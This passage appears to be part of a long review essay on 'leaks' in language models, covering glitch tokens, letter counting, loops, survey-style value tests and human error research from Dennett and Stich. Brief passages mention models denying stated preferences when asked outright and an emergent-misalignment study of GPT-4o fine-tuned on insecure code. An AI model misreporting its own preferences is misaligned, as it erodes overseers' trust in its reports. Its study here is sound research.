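This result doesn't settle the dispute. A neutral answer fits the idea that GPT-4o is indifferent when forced to choose, but then it should be neutral only where its forced choices were unstable, and some were stable enough to produce a ranking. Chatbots' habit of declining to take sides, which Röttger and colleagues saw in nearly all the invalid replies they read, would produce neutral answers whatever the model did when forced to choose. Mazeika and colleagues also note that a model asked outright may deny preferring one country's people to another's. The two groups' underlying disagreement is about which situation reveals the value, and the answer depends on what someone wants to predict. The neutral answers better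 predict what GPT-4o will say in conversation, while the forced ones would matter if someone built it into software that had to rank people and offered no way to abstain.

The figure of ten lives to one is more fragile than the ranking behind it. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves of the form U(N) = a ln N + c, where N is the number of lives, and read the exchange rates from them. If two countries have the same a, the number of lives in one that equals a single life in the other is

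exp(difference in c / a)

With an invented difference of 1.15, the exchange rate is 3.2 to 1 if a is 1 and 10 to 1 if a is 0.5. A small a means that the model's choices barely respond to the number of lives. A model with a small a and a slight lean towards one country can therefore produce a very high exchange rate, so the slope of the curve deserves as much attention as the ratio.

### Making one option better

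A preference should also carry over to new cases. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this with outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They turned each outcome into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable. An invented example runs from a species that barely survives in zoos to one that thrives in the wild. They kept the 100 ladders whose ranking another model, GPT-5.5, reliably confirmed. They then had models choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, ten times with the options in each order. A model should choose a better version over the same statement at least as often as it chooses a worse one.

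On average, 59.5% of the resulting curves never dipped, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1% across 16 model set-ups. The models could tell the versions apart, picking the better one 97.3% of the time when they compared two versions of the same outcome directly. The curves also generally rose. The best-fitting curve without dips accounted for about 93% of the variation in the choices, and a version's place on its ladder helped predict held-out choices. Most models therefore responded to the improvements, but unevenly, and Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that larger models were more consistent.

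A model that ignored the ladder and always preferred the unrelated statement would pass their main measure every time, because a completely flat curve never dips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but its curves were notably flat, and it had the smallest share of curves with a statistically reliable upward trend (58%). At the low end, the base model scored 10.1%, but it was the only model they scored from its probabilities, where any tiny dip counts as a failure. Although the dips are real, these problems make the ranking of models on this measure hard to interpret.

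Position bias of a constant strength can't explain the dips. At the temperature of 0 that Ajayi and colleagues used, steadily better versions would first lose in both orders, then win only in the favoured position, then win in both, so the average over the two orders would rise from 0 to 0.5 to 1 and never fall. Something else must vary between versions, perhaps the wording, since Ajayi and colleagues suspect the models are sensitive to it. The dips are a failure of the agent description, but they don't count as an abstraction leak until someone shows which low-level fact predicts them. They may even reflect the character. Consistency was lowest on religion and personal freedom, where people disagree, and highest on life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be faithfully reproducing the contradictions in their training text.

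### Claims that hold up

Getting the same result from repeated tests in one format is weak evidence that it will hold in another. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found that models' personality scores barely changed over five neutral trials but shifted when the prompt placed the model in a particular location or described an event. The conscientiousness score of AutoGen, a framework for building AI agents, fell by nearly 20 points in several locations.

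Broad claims about the direction of a model's political views hold up better than precise ones. GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass under all ten of Röttger and colleagues' wordings, though their exact positions moved. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 study by David Rozado in which models' political leanings kept their direction across different tests. It is therefore reasonable to describe those models as leaning left on multiple-choice political tests, but not to describe them by a pair of coordinates. The words "multiple-choice" are worth keeping because the free-form answers moved to the right.

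Repeating a test with a different questionnaire is a harder check on a finding than rewording the questions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made its answers to a moral questionnaire depend much more on the persona it was told to play. On the Big Five Inventory, this dependence also rose, by 88%, compared with 1% after training on secure code. Part of the rise may come from more extreme ratings, which would widen the differences between personas on any questionnaire that uses a rating scale. The share of ratings at either end of the scale rose from 29.8% to 60.4%. A task without ratings could rule out this explanation.

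Behaviour in tasks is a better check than a questionnaire, and the two sometimes disagree. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models given a persona described themselves in almost the same way at the sixth and eighteenth turns of a conversation, so the questionnaire alone would have suggested that the character was stable. But observers who rated the conversations saw the assigned traits fade, most of all for strong personas described in prose.

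Mazeika and colleagues compared their utilities with choices made without lettered options, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60% of the time, so the utilities imperfectly predict what a model will say in this format. Stating a choice about a painting is also different from acting on one.

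Gemma's distress is better supported, because Soligo and colleagues measured it in the model's replies to tasks rather than in a questionnaire. Sometimes a description fits everything a model does within one task. In the hotel-style choice experiment, when Gemini 3.1 Pro was told to play a student and choose the most budget-friendly option, price alone predicted every choice it made. But the prompt supplied that trait, so the result doesn't show how the model chooses without the instruction.

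Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the setting that prompted the concern, varying the format, and limiting claims to that setting. An employer who wants to know whether a chatbot favours individualist applicants would do better to have it rate pairs of real application letters in both orders, with and without written reasons, than to give it a survey about individualism.

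## Whether leaks shrink with scale, post-training and reasoning

Chatbots miscount letters less often than they did in 2024, but that alone doesn't show that developers are gradually fixing the leaks, because a new chatbot usually differs from the one before it in several ways at once. It may have more weights and more post-training, write out its reasoning before answering, and use tools, such as running code. A user who sees it count the r's in "strawberry" correctly can't tell which change was responsible, or whether it would get another word right.

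A leak can stop showing even though its cause remains. Giving a model letters instead of tokens would remove the cause of its letter-counting errors. A model that spells the word out before counting still receives tokens but compensates for them. A model that has only learned that the answer to this question is "three" still has the leak, and the errors will return with an unfamiliar word.

Telling these apart requires comparing models that differ as little as possible. In the table below, the figures for tokens come from Tang and colleagues, and those for numbers come from Ni. The loop measurements come from two papers, one by Pipis and colleagues and the other by Duan, Pang and colleagues. Gu and colleagues measured random digits. The letter counts come from an appendix to Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*.

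| Measure | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of vocabulary the model can't repeat | Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion weights | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| Share it can repeat but not spell or measure | Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion weights | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| Letters counted correctly | GPT-5.4, reasoning off to on | 76.8% | 100% |
| Tasks on shorter numbers, correct | Gemini 3, minimal to high reasoning | 92.5% | 86.4% |
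| Tasks on longer numbers, correct | Gemini 3, minimal to high reasoning | 63.4% | 85.0% |
| Answers that loop under greedy decoding | Qwen, 1.5 to 32 billion weights | 76% | 37% |
| Problems where the model repeats whole statements | Open models without reasoning training, then with it | 0–2.9% | 4–45% |
| Share of "random" digits that are the model's favourite | OLMo3-7B, base to post-trained | Under 14% | 69% |

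Only the letter and number rows compare a model with itself. The row on repeated statements compares different groups of models, so it is the weakest of the eight.

### What a larger model fixes

The ten models Tang and colleagues studied include two pairs that share a tokenizer but differ greatly in size. If a token counts as a glitch token whenever the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, Llama 3.1 70B has 28% fewer glitch tokens than the 8B version. The table splits the failures by type to show where the improvement came from. Its last row compares two successive models of the same size.

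| Models | Tokens they can't repeat | Tokens they repeat but can't spell or measure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 11,733 and 10,049 (14% fewer) | 10,293 and 5,829 (43% fewer) |
| Gemma 4, E4B and 31B | 23,464 and 21,740 (7% fewer) | 24,823 and 14,305 (42% fewer) |
| Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B | 17,377 and 16,884 (3% fewer) | 13,663 and 12,567 (8% fewer) |

Larger models seem to learn more about spelling from the same limited evidence. Scale has much less effect on copying. We would expect this if many copying failures involve tokens that barely appear in the training text, and so have barely trained embeddings, because adding parameters doesn't add examples of those tokens.

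A model's total number of weights can also be a misleading measure of its scale. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B stores 35 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token, and it fails to repeat 18,444 tokens, more than the 27-billion-weight model of the same generation. Tang and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning and capped every answer at 64 tokens, so their figures don't show whether reasoning helps with glitch tokens, though it would have to start from the same faulty embeddings.

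Scale helps models count letters because they can memorise the counts. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) notes that a letter's count in a word is the sum of its counts in the word's tokens, so a model could in principle store a table of counts per token and add them up. For Llama 3's 128,256 tokens and 26 letters, the table would have about 3.3 million entries, nearly all of them zero. That is small beside 8 billion weights, so the model is more likely to lack evidence about spelling than room to store it.

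*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three sizes of Qwen3.5 count the characters in a word or random string. With four worked examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 69.8% at 2 billion weights to 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion. On a harder task, extracting the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words, the two larger Qwen models both scored 0.5%. The best of the eight models tested, gpt-oss-20b, scored 6.75%.

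The tokenizer still affected the larger models. Larni and colleagues matched English words with random strings of the same length, which tokenizers cut into smaller pieces (1.9 characters per token, compared with 3.2 for English). Of 197 comparisons, 25 showed a clear difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. Unfamiliarity can't explain this, since the random strings were the unfamiliar ones. The paper also reports that accuracy on English words falls as the number of tokens rises, but words with more tokens are usually longer, so that result is harder to interpret.

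*Say Anything but This* (2026) also argues that tokenizer failures don't reflect a model's size, based on more than 11,000 attempts by ten open models to replace one word and leave the rest of the text unchanged. In the failures it describes, however, the model wrote the right word with different tokens, so the text looked identical and a user would not have noticed anything wrong.

### Counting letters with reasoning on and off

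Halimeh and colleagues gave six commercial models five counting questions, 100 times each, with reasoning off and again with reasoning set high. One question asked for the r's in "raspberry". Three used invented words, such as "waspbewwy", and one asked about a letter that was not in the word. They also checked how often each model spelled out the word in its visible answer.

| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning on | Spelled the word out in its answer, reasoning off |
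|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 100% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6% | 96.0% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.0% | 100% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column explains most of the differences between companies. With reasoning off, Claude still spelled out the word in its visible answer, so turning reasoning on brought no further improvement. GPT-5.4 usually answered in one sentence and spelled out the word only in its hidden reasoning. Turning reasoning off therefore affects models differently, and comparing two companies' models with reasoning off partly measures how much they write in their answers.

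Spelling out the word compensates for the tokenizer by putting each letter in the model's context, probably as its own token, so the model can count them. The word itself still arrives as the same tokens, and GPT-5.4 and its smaller version fail again when they have no room to write. The test did not include GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.

### Why a correct "strawberry" proves little

Famous examples can enter later training data, and *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* notes that small variants of the "strawberry" question trip up recent models even though many have improved on the original. Halimeh and colleagues found that, with reasoning off, GPT-5.4 counted the three r's in "raspberry" correctly 95 times out of 100 but never counted the three w's in "waspbewwy" correctly, so testing only the real word would have made the problem look nearly solved.

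Memorisation doesn't explain all of the results. GPT-5.4 also counted the single s in "laspbelly" correctly in 99 of 100 tries and the five b's in "baspbebbby" in 90, and it could not have memorised those answers. Its errors on "waspbewwy" may come from something particular to that word, such as how the tokenizer splits it. GPT-5.4-mini got "raspberry" right only 5 times, so the smaller model either never learned the answer or did not retain it. Asking each question 100 times gives a precise figure for that word but little information about others, so the experiment has five items rather than 500.

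Earlier work supports the suspicion that models answer a famous question correctly because they have seen that question before. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that the frequency of a word or its tokens had no significant effect on errors. Errors depended most on how many letters appeared more than once, and most models failed on words where a letter appears more than twice. If seeing a word often doesn't teach a model to count its letters, word frequency doesn't explain a sudden improvement on one well-known word.

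*LLM The Genius Paradox* avoided the famous case by drawing 500 words at random from a word list. Random strings are safer because they can't have appeared in a quiz. For decimals, an experimenter could draw new pairs for every run, including pairs in which the longer number is larger. Glitch tokens have the same problem, since OpenAI appears to have patched ChatGPT's replies to " SolidGoldMagikarp" within weeks of the first reports. A patch for a published list of strings doesn't show whether the model handles unlisted strings any better.

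### When reasoning costs more than it gives

Reasoning helps most on tasks where a model must track individual characters in text. Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *SubTokenTest*, asked models to work out the final text from a record of keystrokes, including backspaces. DeepSeek-V3 got none of these right, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 94%. V3 averaged 21 tokens on the keystroke tasks, and R1 averaged 2,102.

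Those two models also differ in post-training, so comparing o4-mini with itself under a small and a large reasoning allowance is cleaner. When it had to restore text in which look-alike characters had replaced some letters, the larger allowance raised its accuracy from 20% to 47% and used about five times as many tokens. Smaller models benefited less reliably. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate R1 did better than the ordinary version at writing keystroke records (42% versus 13%) but worse at restoring text (1% versus 12%). Hou and colleagues also found that accuracy rose and then fell as models used more reasoning tokens.

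Reasoning can lower a model's accuracy on an easy task. Larni and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B whether strings were palindromes. Without examples, reasoning raised its accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%, but with four examples it lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 88.6%. Nearly all of that drop came from real palindromes, of which the model recognised 77% with reasoning and 91% without. Larni and colleagues suggest that writing out the steps interferes with a judgement that was already reliable, but they didn't test this.

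Ni's figures for Gemini 3 follow the same pattern. High reasoning helped with longer numbers and hurt with shorter ones, and it used 6,247 tokens per question instead of 293. These figures may be unreliable, because Ni also reports that Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning solved only 26.4% of a set of reworded school arithmetic problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 75.7%, although leading models score above 95% on the original problems. Scores that low may reflect trouble in collecting or marking the answers. Ni gives no score for 9.11 against 9.9, so the results don't show whether reasoning fixes that error. It can't reliably fix it if the model writes the whole-number rule into its working, as Qwen2.5 did.

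The cost also includes loops. Reasoning models loop more often than others, but they also write much more, and a longer answer has more chances to go wrong. Suppose that a model without reasoning loops in 1% of its answers. If the chance per token stayed the same, answers 20 times as long would loop

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

of the time. Length alone could therefore account for much of the gap between 0–2.9% and 4–45%. Pipis and colleagues found a further cause in the errors that small models make when they learn from a larger model's reasoning. To separate the two causes, an experimenter could report loops per thousand tokens instead of per answer.

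### Post-training, random choice and questionnaires

Post-training can create a leak, such as OLMo3's bias towards the digit 3. In Gu and colleagues' server test, the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro did not choose more evenly than Gemini 3 Flash, and an attacker could exploit it slightly more easily. Reasoning can compensate if the model writes out a long random string and derives its choice from it, as in Misaki and Akiba's method, but ordinary reasoning did not help the Gemini models.

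In other cases post-training mostly hides a behaviour. ChatGPT's conversational training, for example, hid memorised text that users could still extract by asking it to repeat a word. By contrast, training a model to answer string questions by writing programs compensates for the tokenizer, even on new words.

The effect of model size on questionnaire answers depends on what researchers measure. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models chose more consistently between different outcomes. Ajayi and colleagues found no such improvement when they made one outcome steadily better, and Tosato and colleagues found that question order still changed the ratings of the largest models they tested. These results are compatible, since a model can have firm preferences between very different things and still change a rating from 4 to 5 when the questions come in another order.

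Some of Khan and colleagues' results changed when they asked a model for its reasons before a rating, but that experiment doesn't show which version was more stable. Halimeh and colleagues' main experiment is more informative about layout. They had 3,600 simulated shoppers, running on the same six models, choose groceries in an online shop. In one condition, the shop had preselected one product in each category. From the coefficients they report, a typical shopper running Gemini 3.5 Flash would keep the preselected product about 84% of the time with reasoning off and 48% with it on. With nothing preselected, it would choose that product about half the time with reasoning on or off, so reasoning removed the effect of preselection. For GPT-5.4, the share keeping the preselected product fell only from 84% to 73%, and for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 it barely changed.

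A shopper might take a preselected product as a recommendation, so preselection is not a pure layout effect. Reasoning also made some models more responsive to a different cue based on social influence. With that cue, GPT-5.4-mini chose the promoted product 91% of the time with reasoning off and 99% with it on. A considerate assistant could weigh the meaning of such a cue, so responding to it more strongly is not a leak, though it may still lead to poor purchases.

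### Running code

A program that counts the r's in "strawberry" will be right every time because it works on the characters. Larni and colleagues recommend ordinary software for tasks such as finding the text at a given position, which every model they tried failed to do. Using code doesn't change how the model itself handles letters, so it compensates for the leak without removing it.

Code also depends on what the model gives it. Ni observes that the model must still turn the question into the right calculation. If it treats 9.11 and 9.9 as decimals when the user meant software versions, the program will return the wrong answer. Glitch tokens are a harder case because a model that can't repeat a string can't reliably copy it into a program either, and the program will then count the letters of a different string. It is safer for the surrounding software to pass the user's text to the program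 instead of having the model retype it.

Code helps a model choose at random if the generator starts from a different seed each time, which Gemini's programs often failed to ensure. No program can compute the right answer to a questionnaire, but software can shuffle the options and average the results. This corrects the researcher's measurement, though the model remains as likely as before to favour the first option.

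### Models without a fixed tokenizer

The most direct way to remove tokenizer leaks is to stop using a fixed list of tokens. A model can read single bytes, of which there are only 256, but this makes its input much longer. If a token averages four characters, 1,000 tokens of English become about 4,000 bytes. Feed-forward networks have four times as many positions to process, and attention heads have about 16 times as many pairs of positions to compare (8 million instead of 500,000). *Spelling Bee Embeddings* notes that character-level models can match or beat token-based ones given the same data, but need dramatically more compute.

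Newer designs reduce that computation by grouping the bytes inside the model. The Byte Latent Transformer (2024) uses groups of varying length, and H-Net (2025) learns where to cut the text as part of its training. Neither needs a vocabulary that could contain an untrained token for an obscure username. A few byte values never occur in correctly encoded text and would stay untrained, but ordinary messages don't contain them. Such a model might still handle a rare name badly because it had seldom seen that sequence of bytes, but an agent description covers that kind of ignorance well enough.

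Models with access to letters don't always use them well. Hou and colleagues write, citing other work, that such models still struggle with character-level tasks. *Spelling Bee Embeddings* kept the tokenizer but added information about the first 16 bytes of each token to its embedding. It compared two models with about 800 million weights, trained on the same text in the same order, that differed only in this addition. The added information raised accuracy from 12.6% to 27.4% at counting letters and from 10.3% to 16.2% at naming the letter in a given position. Neither model could spell a word backwards. The missing letter information was therefore one cause of the errors, but these small models were also bad at counting.

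Some counting errors don't come from the tokenizer. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) had models count the items in a list, and every model did better with random strings, although the strings took about four times as many tokens. One 32-billion-parameter Qwen model tended to give even numbers, and in one test it answered 12 for 85% of lists with 11 items. Having the model read bytes instead of tokens would probably not change that tendency.

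The decimal error might also persist in byte-level models, because Qwen2.5 made it even though it reads each digit separately. A long run of one letter would still give a byte-level model a run of identical inputs, like those that create false attention sinks in Llama. Loops, uneven random choices and position bias arise when a model predicts its next output or chooses from a list of options, regardless of the units it reads.

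## Human illusions and slips as a precedent

Loops, lopsided random choices and position bias will probably outlast today's tokenizers, so it matters whether a system can have leaks and still be worth describing as an agent. We predict other people from their beliefs and desires, and those predictions sometimes fail in ways that only facts about eyes, habits or memory explain. We still think a friend has beliefs when she misjudges the length of a line or pours orange juice on her cereal. By the same reasoning, a leak alone doesn't show that the agent description of a language model is wrong.

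This argument removes an objection to crediting chatbots with beliefs, but it isn't evidence that they have any. Like people, a faulty calculator goes wrong in ways that only its parts explain, yet nobody credits it with beliefs. The argument also assumes that human failures resemble a chatbot's closely enough to serve as a precedent.

### Failures that people's beliefs don't explain

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length differ only at their ends. One has ordinary arrowheads, and the other has arrowheads turned inside out, which make it look longer even to someone who has measured both lines. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor took this as evidence that vision is a module, a mental system that works from its own limited information and can't draw on most of what the viewer knows. The beliefs of a viewer who has measured the lines predict that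 she will say they are equal and bet money on it, but not how they look to her.

Psychologists disagree about what causes the Müller-Lyer illusion. In 1966 Segall, Campbell and Herskovits compared seventeen cultures and reported that people in some of them hardly saw it. According to Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*, researchers thought that growing up among rectangular rooms trained people's visual systems to read angles in a way that produces the illusion. Amir and Firestone (2025) reject this explanation in *Is visual perception WEIRD?* because other animals are subject to the illusion, it works without straight lines, and children who gain sight after being born blind see it too. Other researchers have since reported large differences between city dwellers in Britain and America and villagers in rural Namibia on several other figures,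 so the role of culture remains open.

The illusion is a leak on either account, because growing up among right angles is not a belief or a reason to see one line as longer. If culture explains the illusion, it resembles a glitch token, which depends on what the training text contained. If it comes from how visual systems are built, it is more like the false attention sinks that a repeated word produces.

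Many slips of action come from habit. Donald Norman's *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) proposes that a practised sequence runs by itself once triggered, so a familiar routine can take over from a similar one. In one of his examples, a person who had recently been playing cards counted photocopies and followed ten with "jack, queen, king". James Reason's *Human Error* (1990) calls such errors "strong but wrong", because people tend to do what they most often do in similar settings. The word "jack" is surprising if we know only that the person meant to count pages, but not if we also know about the card games. A chatbot that ranks 9.11 above 9.9 because it has seen so many dates and version numbers would be making a similar error.

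People are also bad at being random. In a 1972 review of experiments, Willem Wagenaar found that people consistently failed to produce random sequences, most often because they switched between options too much. A fair coin switches between heads and tails on half of its flips, while people's invented sequences commonly switch on about 60%. Most of the models that Van Koevering and Kleinberg tested switched on about 70%. Bar-Hillel, Peer and Acquisti (2014) found that about 80% of people who imagine a series of coin tosses start with heads, and that mentioning tails first in the instructions could reverse this preference. GPT-4's 89% for a single flip looks less strange beside that figure. But the 80% is a share of many people who each answered once, whereas the 89% comes from one model answering the same request repeatedly. A person asked repeatedly would remember their earlier answers,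 which would affect the later ones.

Surveys give the closest human parallel to position bias. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), repeated an older experiment in which interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should admit reporters from Communist countries. About 55% said yes when this question came first, and about 75% did when they had just been asked whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. The agent description can explain this difference, since people who have claimed a right for their own side may feel bound to grant it to the other. It is harder to explain another result from the book this way. On some questions, people were more likely to choose an answer when the interviewer read it last, and although the last option is easier to remember, that is no reason to agree with it.

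The fifth case involves people and machines making the same mistake. Image-recognition programs can mistake a cat for a dog after changes too small for people to notice, and many researchers took this as a sign that the programs see quite differently from us. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) looked for changes that would fool several programs at once, even after the image passed through a simulated human retina. According to Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the altered cats gained features that look doglike to people too, and people who saw the images only briefly tended to classify them as dogs. The short exposure left viewers little time to check their first impression, so the nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a test with reasoning switched off.

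### Can an agent description allow for mistakes?

The five cases support the precedent only if describing people in terms of beliefs and desires still works when they make mistakes. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981, reprinted 2011), the philosopher Stephen Stich argued that Dennett's version does not. Dennett's method assumes that the system is rational, and an ideally rational system would believe everything that follows from its beliefs and would never contradict itself.

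Stich objects that assuming people are ideally rational rules out ordinary explanations of error. Suppose an astronaut sets the controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. We might say he made an arithmetic mistake, or forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. Neither explanation makes sense if he is ideally rational. The same problem would affect psychologists who study bad reasoning. In a puzzle by Peter Wason, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7 and must say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose the E, often with the 4, although the right answer is the E and the 7. Stich (1985) argues against philosophers who held that no such experiment could show people to be irrational.

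Stich finds two possible defences in Dennett's writings. The "hard line" keeps the ideal of rationality and explains failures from the design or physical stance. The "soft line" allows a range of imperfect agents, each with particular defects of memory or reasoning, and uses whichever one best predicts the person. Dennett had doubts about the soft line, which he compared to adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess, under which a game with no more than a certain number of illegal moves would still be legal.

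Stich argues against the hard line with the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little change. Stich's first thought is that the boy isn't yet good at doing sums in his head. Dennett's account would lead us to expect him to conclude instead that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or means to cheat him.

Dennett (1981) used the same boy in his reply, *Making Sense of Ourselves*. Lemonade costs 12 cents, and the boy takes a quarter and hands back a dime and a penny. If the customer points out the mistake, we expect the boy to look surprised, blush, apologise and hand over two more cents. We predict this from ordinary beliefs and desires, since he thought he had given the right change and doesn't want to cheat anyone. It is much harder to say exactly which belief produced the mistake. He might have subtracted wrongly, confused two coins or lost track halfway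 through. Dennett answers that we can drop to a lower level and look at how the boy does sums, without crediting him with any exact false belief. Likewise, we can investigate how Llama compares 9.11 and 9.8 without first deciding whether it believes that 9.11 is larger.

The reply works well for the boy partly because the lower-level explanation covers only one sum, and the agent description applies again as soon as he hears the complaint. *Atribución de intencionalidad y racionalidad*, a critical study of Dennett, contrasts this case with things that we can't assume to be rational at all. Saying that a table wants to support things doesn't help predict whether it will hold a refrigerator. A chatbot falls somewhere between the boy and the table, depending on how often its users have to resort to the lower-level explanation and whether they can return to the agent description.

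Stich proposes a different account, in which we measure other people against ourselves, not an ideal. To say what someone believes, we imagine being in their place, so we easily understand mistakes that we make too. He illustrates this with two factory workers. Oscar, a safety engineer, failed to stop an operation that led to an explosion. His data implied a danger, but nobody could have worked that out until a mathematician proved a theorem six months later. We excuse him without doubting that he has beliefs. Otto had only to memorise a few instructions, including one to order an evacuation if a red light flashed. He admits that he knew the instruction, saw the light and was paying attention, but says it never occurred to him to give the order. We can't imagine making that mistake ourselves, so we suspect a hidden motive.

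Stich's account explains much of how people react to chatbots. Children often treat the digits after a decimal point as a whole number, so it seems natural to say that a chatbot "thinks" 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Failing to copy a word printed in the request is more like Otto's failure, and readers of the " petertodd" completions did look for a hidden character. But their search for a motive didn't help predict which other tokens would fail. Here Stich's account describes how people ascribe beliefs better than it shows when ascribing them is useful.

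Stich and Dennett also disagree about what a belief is, which affects how useful the precedent is. For Stich, beliefs are inner states that help to cause behaviour, so brain research could in principle show that people don't have any. Dennett treats them more as tools for prediction. Yet he conceded that if we discovered that some "people" were puppets remotely controlled by Martians, we would reconsider whether they had beliefs. Stich replies that the puppets would be as predictable as before, so if the discovery matters, our ordinary idea of belief must concern what goes on inside. If he is right, a leak in a chatbot matters mainly for what explaining it reveals about the chatbot's inner workings.

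Dennett imagines two robots, Ruth and Sally, whose actions people can predict exactly as they would predict those of a woman called Mary. Ruth has the same internal processes as Mary, but Sally gets the same results by a different method, so her delays and errors may not match Mary's. Errors can therefore be good evidence of how a system works, even when a description in terms of beliefs predicts the actions of both kinds of system equally well.

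### What a mistake says about ability

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim" but has misspoken, whereas someone who can't understand a Mandarin sentence because they know no Mandarin lacks competence.

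Behaviour can hide competence for a long time. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that objects fall. In puppet shows, they look longer at objects that float without support, which suggests that they expect things to fall. Other failures remain even when the test is fairer. Chimpanzees can't produce English speech sounds, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

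Firestone recommends three ways to make tests fair to both people and machines: give machines human limitations, give people machine limitations, and fit the task to each. As an example of the second, he and a colleague showed people meaningless patterns that image programs confidently label as familiar objects. People would never spontaneously call one of these patterns a crossword puzzle, but when they had to choose from a short list of labels, as the programs do, they agreed with the programs more often than expected by chance.

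His rules are useful for language models too. Uzan and Pinter told models to answer a letter-counting question with only a number. A comparable test for people would replace each word with a code number and ask for an immediate answer, from memory, about its spelling, and most people would do badly. GPT-5.4's counting errors with reasoning switched off therefore probably came more from the constraint on its answers than from a lack of ability. In Tang and colleagues' "fortawesome" example, the constraint came from the token instead.

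Some failures may be more like Nim's. Firestone cites an experiment that tested whether image networks could tell if two simple shapes were the same. People learned one version of the task from six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. None of his three rules explains that gap, so he accepts it as a deep difference, at least for networks of that design. A possible example among language models is the small model that still couldn't spell a word backwards after researchers added letter information to its embeddings.

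*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) warns against two ways of underrating models, which are overlooking outside factors that stop a model from showing what it can do and dismissing a method as incompetent because people don't use it. By that reasoning, Claude's use of two parallel calculations to add 36 and 59 counts as competent even if people don't add that way. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes a related bias, "anthropofabulation", which means scoring machines against an inflated picture of human ability. An evaluator can easily do this by comparing a chatbot's worst answer with that of a careful person who has a pencil and plenty of time.

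A defender of a model could also use the distinction between competence and performance to excuse any failure, by attributing it to performance. Anyone who claims that a model has an ability despite its failures should therefore name the constraint that hides the ability and predict that the model will succeed without that constraint. The claim about letter counting meets this standard, because spelling the word out first helps. For the decimal error, nobody has yet shown which constraint to remove.

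### Where the precedent is weaker

Reason found that people detect their slips of action quickly and fairly reliably, but often need others to point out a mistaken plan. When an illusion makes equal lines look unequal, knowing about it doesn't make them look equal, but a person who knows can measure them with a ruler. A model that runs code to count letters does something comparable.

Models correct themselves in some settings but not others. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose digits more evenly when its prompt included its earlier choices, and Claude often recovers from a single bad token. However, the models in Xie's examples stated that 9.11 was larger and then defended it, and chatbots searching for a seahorse emoji recognised each wrong animal and then produced another. Models differ most clearly from people when they get stuck in loops, because people tend to stop once they notice they are repeating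 themselves.

The precedent would also be stronger if models, like people, failed mostly in rare or difficult cases. But people's failures are not all rare, since anyone asked to invent a random sequence will do it badly. And some of the leaks in models are rare, such as those from under-trained tokens. A better question is whether people and models find the same things difficult. Overall scores can't answer it, but a standard measure of agreement can:

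κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a person and a model each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right or both wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the questions. If they missed the same ten questions, they would agree on all 100, and κ would be 1. If each missed a different ten, they would agree on 80, and κ would be −0.11. Their scores are the same in both cases, but experience with people would help a user guess where the model will go wrong only if the two miss the same questions. A person who can see the word "raspberry" can easily count its r's, so GPT-5.4-mini's failures on such questions lower the agreement.

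Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared models with people more directly in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* They gave nine models pairs of survey questions that differed in ways known to affect people, such as the order of the answers or the use of "forbid" in place of "not allow". The models generally did not shift as people do, and those post-trained on human preferences were among the least humanlike. Even models that shifted in the human direction were also sensitive to changes, such as typing errors, that made no significant difference to people. Order effects in people are therefore a poor guide to order effects in chatbots, and it isn't enough to say that people have biases too. The models date from 2023, and newer ones may behave differently.

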